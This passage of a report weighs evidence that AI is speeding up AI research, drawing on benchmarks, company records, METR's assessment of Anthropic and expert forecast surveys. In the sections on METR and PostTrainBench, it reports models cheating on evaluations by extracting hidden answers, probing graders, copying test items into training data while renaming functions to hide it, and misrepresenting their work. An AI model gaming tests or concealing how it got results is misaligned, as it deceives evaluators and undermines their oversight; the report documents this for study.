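Leaving out the public tasks had a larger effect, reducing Opus 4.6's horizon from just under 12 hours to about 7. Most of the difference came from RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research tasks. On the four RE-Bench tasks that Opus 4.5 had not fully mastered, its success rates ranged from 0 to 50 percent, while Opus 4.6's ranged from 86 to 100 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

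These four tasks are some of the most direct evidence about the loop, because they are small pieces of AI research. They are all a particular kind of research, in which the system tries to push a score as high as it can. METR notes that Opus 4.6 does particularly well on such tasks, including Anthropic's own tests of AI research. Speeding up the code that trains a model is also a task of this kind, since the training time immediately shows whether a change helped. In 2025, the best AI agents tested on Zhao and colleagues' NanoGPT Speedrunning Benchmark recovered only 46 percent of the speedup that people had achieved in training a small language model, even with hints.

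Cheating makes the newest results even harder to interpret. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its early submissions to find out how the final test would work. The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts.

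| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting every attempt in which a system cheats as a failure could understate its ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting these attempts as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out avoids both problems but removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting figures robust.

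METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other test scores and the long-term trend suggested it was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI supplied those scores and had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### From time horizons to research speed

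Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR's tasks are contrived, and that its human times come from a very small and biased sample of the researchers' peers. A biased sample would affect the level of the horizons more than their growth. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones. This is possible, because METR estimated the human times for most of the long tasks.

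The criticism of the tasks is more serious, and METR largely accepts it. Its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while most jobs involve other people, vague goals and knowledge that workers build up over years. METR found that AI systems perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. One of the metric's main creators wrote in a January note on its limits (METR, 2026) that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a system to use a computer by looking at the screen.

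The note also explains why a longer horizon doesn't translate directly into faster research. If a system needs half as many interventions from people, its remaining failures may be more complicated and each take longer to fix. To calculate the speedup, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing the rest of the work themselves. Time horizons are therefore good evidence that AI systems have improved enormously at one kind of work, but they don't measure the rate of feedback used in the mathematical models.

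### PostTrainBench

Companies build a language model in two stages. Pre-training on a huge amount of text produces a base model, which can continue a passage but often ignores instructions. Post-training turns the base model into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do post-training by themselves.

In each run, an agent received a small base model, a test on which to improve it, internet access and ten hours on one high-end chip, but no starter code or training data. The agent was not allowed to train on the test questions or replace the base model. A separate language model checked for violations, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score. Each agent worked with four base models and seven tests, which covered mathematics, science, coding, health advice, creative writing and the use of other software.

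| Version of the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 7.5% |
| Base model with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Base model after the best agent's post-training | 23.2% |
| Official version from the model's developer | 51.1% |

The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, tripled the base model's score. But putting a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, produced most of that gain. Base models often lose marks for giving the right answer in the wrong format. Rank and colleagues therefore expect agents to reach about 30 percent fairly easily, but think getting close to the official score will be much harder.

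The average also combines very different results. With Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 1.5 to about 76 percent on function calling, in which a model has to write a correct request to another program, but reached only 5 percent on competition mathematics. Another agent trained one of Google's base models to 89 percent on function calling, compared with 67 percent for Google's official version. The comparison favors the agent, because it trained the model for a single test, while Google wanted a model that could do many things. The result still matters for the loop, because AI companies also have narrow problems with clear scores.

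The agents varied little in their methods. Almost all used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and then spent their time revising the data and settings. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. Ten hours may be too short to justify trying an unfamiliar method, so the test can't show what agents would invent with more time. However, when Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, the agents often stopped before using even ten.

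Agents cheated here too. Rank and colleagues found 23 violations across five agents, and the most successful agent committed 12 of them in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. An agent using a different model, Kimi K2.5, repeatedly failed to train its base model and submitted a ready-made assistant instead. A company that gave its research to such agents would have to check their results carefully, which would use up some of the time it saved.

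Scores have risen quickly. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9 percent, and one using Opus 4.6 scored 23.2 percent about six months later. In November 2026, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 30.8 percent on one of the four base models, compared with 44.8 percent for the official version. These later figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier averages, which cover all four base models. They suggest that the gap has narrowed a great deal, though unevenly. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the official version on function calling by 93.5 to 84 percent but scored only 13.6 percent on creative writing, compared with the official version's 49.2 percent.

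People are also building systems to do well on this test. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several that organise the agent's planning, data collection and training. RSI-Dojo itself generates many post-training tasks for agents to learn from. If this kind of training spreads, higher scores will partly reflect practice at this type of task, making it harder to tell how well the agents would handle an unfamiliar problem.

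### Research without a clear score

In PostTrainBench, people chose the goal and a program measured success. Researchers usually have to find a question worth asking, decide which experiments would answer it, and judge whether the answer is convincing. An agent can find out within minutes whether a change raised a test score, but no program can determine whether the comparison was fair or whether the result will still matter when models are ten times larger.

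Chan and colleagues report that an automated research pipeline described in *Nature* in 2026 came up with research ideas, tested them in experiments and wrote a paper, which reviewers accepted for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. They call it an early proof of concept, which seems right because workshops usually demand less than the main conference, and reviewers can accept a competent paper that doesn't help anyone build better AI. In 2025, Tie and colleagues had found that no existing system could complete the full cycle from reading the literature to producing validated results.

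One accepted paper can't show how reliably a system does this kind of work. Chan and colleagues write that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat, misrepresent what they have done or fail to finish a task, so people have to step in. Even OpenAI's GPT-6 fails at some debugging problems from the company's research that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

PostTrainBench and most of METR's tasks don't test whether AI systems can choose a research question or judge the result, so high scores may not mean that these systems can do research independently.

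Clear scores may overstate what AI systems can do for another reason. METR pointed out in a January note that developers can turn any task that a program can grade into a training exercise. AI systems therefore get the most practice at the kind of task that is easiest to put in a test. To avoid this problem entirely, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the companies' own training exercises, which is hard for a small organisation.

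The division between engineering and judgement isn't absolute. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems can in some situations predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed. Anthropic has built automated alignment researchers, agents that work on making AI systems behave as people intend. Chan and colleagues also report that on one AI safety problem, AI systems working on their own produced better solutions than human experts. These results suggest that AI systems' judgement can improve too. But picking the better of two ideas is easier than coming up with a good one, and success on a single problem may not carry over to others.

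The work left to people is the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes. If engineering takes up half the time in a research project, even instant engineering would only double the speed of research. The gain would be smaller if people had to spend extra time correcting the agents, but larger if faster engineering let researchers try ideas they would otherwise have to abandon.

### Trials with software developers

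METR has also directly measured whether AI helps people work faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. Most developers who used AI chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

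Tasks took the developers 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with a 95 percent interval of 2 to 39 percent. Before they began, they had expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24 percent, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40 percent.

The result doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's time horizons. The tasks took two hours on average, about twice the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR also bases its horizons on how long tasks take people who are new to them, whereas these developers knew their projects extremely well and had to meet high standards for code. The trial shows that experienced people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them, which is a reason to be careful with the companies' reports of their own productivity. It doesn't show that AI slows down beginners,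 or that later systems slow down anyone.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18 percent less time when they could use AI, and the new ones took 4 percent less. The confidence intervals ran from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones, so neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

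METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer completed none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse. Some participants worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

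METR calls the new data "only very weak evidence" for how much the benefit has grown. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the same data more strongly, as a sign that newer models materially speed up developers. The more cautious interpretation fits the data better. AI tools probably helped developers more by late 2025 than they had early that year, but the trial doesn't show how much more. It also tested ordinary software development rather than AI research, and the AI systems it used are now about a year old.

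To get around the problem, METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, as well as trials in which each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. In May, METR (2026) surveyed people about how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work around March 2026. METR considers such surveys a useful addition to other evidence because they are cheap, but flawed because people find it hard to answer complicated quantitative questions. In its 2025 trial, developers who had just finished the work couldn't tell whether AI had made them faster or slower.

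## What records from inside AI companies show

Finding out whether the feedback loop is already running inside AI companies requires evidence from their own records about how much of the research AI does and whether progress has become faster. Tests of AI systems can't settle the question.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Jack Clark co-wrote, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the share of production code, by line, that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. Anthropic measured the share itself and mentions no outside check.

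In a statement that Chan and colleagues quote from a METR report, Google says it uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". The statement doesn't give a share of code, so readers cannot compare it with Anthropic's 80 percent.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction, while at AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in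 August. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it was at AL5.

Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its July work records and Slack messages, which it sorted into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. Both copies could misjudge what counts as leading in the same way. This shared error would make the 26 percent figure unreliable but would be less likely to produce such a steep rise in six months.

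In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully. OpenAI hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

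### Why more automation need not mean faster progress

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, which is only weak evidence of how long it takes.

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours and AI speeds up 80 hours of that work tenfold. Those 80 hours shrink to 8, the other 20 stay the same, and the project takes 28 hours, about 3.6 times faster. If people also had to spend 12 hours checking the AI's work, the project would take 40 hours and the speedup would fall to 2.5. Even if AI did its part instantly and nobody had to check it, the project would still take 20 hours, so it could never go more than five times faster. This is the bottleneck Thorstad describes, which computer scientists call Amdahl's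 law.

At Anthropic, human review has already become the new bottleneck as Claude produces more code. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so employees now build tools to keep track of the agents. Some of this checking can be automated. Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

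The share of code also differs from the share of research, since writing code is only part of a project. The calculation for the 100-hour project applies to the index too. If the 26 percent of work that Claude leads took no time and the rest went at the old speed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speedup would have to come from the work that people and Claude do together.

### What an eightfold increase in code is worth

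The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because the figure counts lines of code regardless of quality. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed in a post that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

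Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. However, Anthropic presents this as work that nobody would otherwise have done. It shouldn't count as four years of research if it was never worth four years of an engineer's time.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, is more impressed by the eightfold increase. He calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, if each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the sceptics dispute his assumption about quality. Anthropic's staff are divided on quality too, though many think Claude's code was roughly as good as human code by mid-2026.

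In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 research staff how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR's trial with software developers had shown how badly people judge their own speed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, employees using the company's best internal model put the gain at about twelvefold in informal polls.

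Even an accurate figure for staff productivity would not show how fast AI is progressing, because progress also depends on computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares several views of how productivity affects AI progress. Its author guesses that progress would double if everyone worked about five times faster, and thinks a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eight times. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. The author interprets this as about a fortyfold gain and considers it far too high.

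The table applies each view to the two staff surveys. It assumes that every doubling of working speed multiplies the pace of progress by the same factor.

| Working speed needed to double the pace of AI progress | Pace if staff work 4 times faster | Pace if staff work 12 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times (Redwood Research) | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 8 times (AI Futures Project) | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
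| about 40 times (Anthropic) | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |

A twelvefold gain for individual researchers could therefore mean that AI progress is nearly three times as fast, or just over one and a half times as fast.

### How much judgement is left to people

Anthropic thinks judgement, such as knowing when to give up on an approach, is the main part of research that AI can't yet take over.

To test this, Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions where a person had made a poor choice. They showed Claude the session up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared this suggestion with the person's choice. It rated the suggestion better 51 percent of the time for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview. But on 127 other moments, where the person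 had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time. Claude is getting better at spotting a way out of a mistake, but it is still far from choosing better than researchers in general.

AI agents did better than human experts on the safety problem of how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

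Anthropic argues that the missing judgement may matter less than it seems, because AI rarely advances through great insights. It says researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it, and that Claude is already good at this. That is a reasonable description of recent years, though it comes from a company that has succeeded at this kind of work. If progress starts to require a new approach, the share of the work that only people can do could grow again.

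### Whether progress has sped up

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 37 tests into a single score (Todd, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning.

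This acceleration is evidence of faster progress but only weak evidence of a feedback loop. It began ten months before Anthropic released its coding agent, when Claude wrote only a few percent of the company's code. If AI systems doing research had caused the acceleration, it should have started later.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes models it hasn't released. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that in spring 2026, Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher on this version than a model released two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. The apparent acceleration depends on where the new trend starts. Growth rose 1.86-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, if the trend starts with Opus 4.5, and more than fourfold if it starts with Opus 4.6, just before the jump.

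Mythos Preview may also have been larger than its predecessors, in which case the jump could have been a one-off. Todd similarly suspected an unusually large increase in training compute, and thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

The technology writer Ramez Naam went further in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), arguing that the rate of progress had not risen. He had earlier used Claude to convert Mythos Preview's score to Epoch's public scale, which made the jump look smaller. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that at least one of the converted scores doesn't match the published one. Still, Naam's reading fits the public evidence fairly well. The blogger thezvi expects very fast progress, but accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only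 at released models can see one step up at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The strongest evidence against Naam comes from unreleased models. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to staff, data on computing power, and test results for these models. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. An Argentine news report, Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, gives the assessment's main estimates.

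| What METR estimated | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | about 2 times | 1.3 to 3 times |
| Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | about 80% | highly uncertain |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which answers Todd's suspicion about a single large model. It also found that Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. Fully autonomous AI work contributed little, though METR saw signs that it would soon matter more.

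METR lists several reasons why its estimate could be wrong. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Epoch's index is some evidence against this, because progress on that index was already nearly twice as fast from April 2024 as before. METR's estimate could also be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress again.

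Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including an analysis of possible bottlenecks, so METR asks readers to trust its judgement more than usual. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to verify, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

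In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and decided that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence, partly because the sample was too small, and that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. METR's willingness to criticize Anthropic makes the November finding more credible, as does the fact that, according to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. The central estimate still comes from one group assessing one company, and the low end of the range is a fairly modest speedup.

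### The twofold threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. As of September 2026, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling due to AI. Thezvi reports that its safety document for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, put the speedup at 1.5 times or more.

Anthropic's prospectus for its planned public share sale warned that the company might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus to say it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects "from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold,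 though it called this assessment uncertain.

As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. By METR's estimates, the case is also close. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is below the threshold, but both numbers are uncertain enough that the true figure could easily be a full doubling. Anthropic's decision is therefore a forecast, and citing it as a measurement of twofold acceleration would be a mistake.

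### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Even a twofold speedup could be a one-time gain, after which progress slows again. Continued acceleration depends on each improvement speeding up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next one, as with r, the returns to research effort.

Suppose the next improvement takes 60 percent more work than the last. If the latest system makes research 50 percent faster, the next improvement takes 1.6/1.5, or about 1.07, times as long as the last, and progress gradually slows. If the latest system makes research 80 percent faster, the next improvement takes only about 0.89 times as long, and if that pattern continues, each step is shorter than the one before. In both cases, progress is faster than it would be without AI.

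Chan and colleagues think the feedback is still too weak for an explosion but getting closer. They base this on *The economics of recursive self-improvement* by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, which came out in July 2026, before METR had finished its study. METR's results are consistent with the feedback getting stronger, but they can't show whether it is now strong enough for an explosion, because they measure how fast Anthropic is moving and not how much each new model adds to that speed.

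The figures that companies publish would not settle the matter. Tadepalli complains that each company reports different statistics and that nobody knows whether these are the important ones. In Tadepalli's simulations, the most informative number by far is how quickly AI comes to use computing power more efficiently. Learning that rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about an explosion, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency gains and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Neither the share of code that Claude writes nor the share of research it leads measures this efficiency.

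### "Sixty years without empirical validation"

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) is the most direct attempt to use the historical record against the idea of an intelligence explosion. El Louadi wrote it at the end of November 2025, shortly before most of these figures appeared. He called the intelligence explosion a hypothesis that had gone sixty years "without empirical validation" and argued that no AI system had ever shown sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement. He said that experiments aimed at it had produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that people had come up with every major new design.

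He was right about autonomous self-improvement, and by the companies' own figures he still is. Anthropic reports no fully autonomous work in any part of its research that it measured, and people still choose the problems. The evidence does not show that AI already builds its successors without human help.

El Louadi's claim that progress has not accelerated is much weaker. He supports it with a graph of steady improvement from 2012 to 2025, but he calculated the line from growth in computing power, using a known, fixed formula, rather than directly from test results. The line therefore couldn't have bent upwards even if better software had made progress much faster. Epoch's index, which does use test results, shows progress accelerating in the middle of the period he examined.

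El Louadi also argues that returns are falling, because between 2020 and 2025 yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the annual gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. MMLU scores can't exceed 100 percent, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top. The rise in spending deserves more weight. He reasons that if AI were improving itself, each further gain should need less human effort and computing power. METR's finding that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute is the first sign of something like this, though it doesn't show that research as a whole now takes fewer resources.

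El Louadi concludes that six decades without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical. Those decades are some evidence against forecasts, like Good's, that one would happen before 2000. But for nearly all of that time no AI system could do useful AI research, so the mechanism Good described could not operate. The informative part of the record begins in about 2025, when companies started to give AI a substantial share of that research, and covers less than two years.

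## Forecasts, expert surveys and their record

Good's forecast failed when the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, but the deadlines for the other famous predictions have not yet passed. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is about four years away. Kurzweil expected human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

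Company leaders have since predicted much earlier dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* cites two examples. In late 2024 Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, predicted that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. On any ordinary reading he was wrong, since Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best systems then, had a time horizon of only about five hours. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in early 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027.

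| Forecaster | Year | Prediction | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | ultraintelligent machine before 2000, more likely than not | failed |
| Vinge | 1993 | superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | human-level AI in 2029, singularity in 2045 | open |
| Musk | 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025 | failed |
| Amodei | 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | open |

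Both failed forecasts predicted too much too soon, but until such a machine exists, only forecasts that are too early can fail. The table therefore can't show whether the open forecasts are too early or too late.

### What the surveys ask

Surveys depend less on one person's enthusiasm. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when machines will have a 50 percent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The 2016 survey gave 2061, the 2022 survey about 2060, the 2023 survey 2047 and the December 2024 survey 2042. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, says that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues. About 10 percent replied, and the analysis included 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those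 companies now publish less at such venues. AI Impacts published this round only in September 2026, when the answers were already 21 months old.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) notes that earlier research found superforecasters' geopolitical forecasts stay accurate over several years. That is a good reason to listen to them, but it doesn't show that they can predict decades ahead when something will be invented.

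The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost at most five times as much as human labour. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039.

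The 2050 date is easy to misread because it leaves out the 20 percent chance that the panel doesn't agree this century that AGI exists. As a rough guide, combining the median answers gives about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, and the chance doesn't pass 50 percent until the late 2050s.

The AI Futures Project gives by far the earliest dates. It forecasts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) reported that all six authors expected this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

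| Source | Date of answers | Who answered | Event | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 1,714 researchers | machines can do every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 774 researchers | machines can do every occupation | 2116 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 researchers in all | machines can do every task | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 researchers in all | machines can do every occupation | 2098 |
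| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | expert panel | most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | superforecasters | most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | six authors | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027, without a slowdown |

The AI Impacts rows show how much wording matters. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some respondents estimated when machines will be able to do every task, and others estimated when "all occupations are fully automatable". Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first. Yet it was 69 years later in 2023 and 56 years later in 2024.

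*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the gap to full automation also requiring economic deployment. Some respondents may have read the question that way, but it was only about whether machines "could be built" to do the work. More likely, the word "occupation" makes people think of surgeons and plumbers, while "task" makes them think of something smaller. Answers differed far more between the two wordings than they changed over eight years of research.

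Definitions don't explain all of the spread, however. Lifland and colleagues also forecast a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work and is close to the institute's definition of AGI. They put the chance of it before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent, while the institute's experts gave about 20 percent by 2039. The experts answered six months earlier and also had to consider cost, but such a large gap must reflect a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Prediction markets fall in between, with central estimates for AGI in the 2030s as of early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Forecasts on sites such as Metaculus, where anyone can enter a prediction, also depend on the definition used, so a date from one of them means little without the exact question.

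### Questions about an intelligence explosion

Almost no surveys include questions about a singularity itself. The 2023 AI Impacts survey came close with three questions about an intelligence explosion, and about 300 researchers answered each one.

In one question, respondents judged the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Twenty-nine percent thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 24 percent gave it about an even chance, and 47 percent thought it unlikely. This scenario is more demanding than Chan and colleagues' definition because it requires technology as a whole to speed up, not just AI. Some of those who rejected it might accept an explosion confined to software.

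The other two questions assumed that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| What happens after machines can do every task | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% |
| Machines become vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

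Bostrom considered a slow takeoff unlikely, but the surveyed researchers' median estimate gave superintelligence only a 10 percent chance of arriving within two years of human-level AI. They thought it more likely than not within thirty years. The survey therefore supports Chalmers's slow version of the argument better than it supports a near-term singularity.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rank AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave an average probability of 35 percent to level 8, 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10. Superforecasters gave level 10 a probability of 8.5 percent. A change comparable to the rise of humans would be a singularity by most definitions, so 11 percent is probably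 the closest thing to an expert estimate of one by 2040. However, the scale ranks the size of the change and not its cause, so a respondent could choose level 10 without expecting AI to improve itself.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about recursive self-improvement. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the survey, 26 percent thought it already existed, another 21 percent expected it within two years, and only 3 percent said it would never happen. Cybernews defined it as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. One could reasonably say that Claude's work at Anthropic meets the first half of that definition and that no existing system meets the second. Even if Cybernews had chosen the researchers at random, the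 26 percent figure could be off by eight or nine points because the sample was so small.

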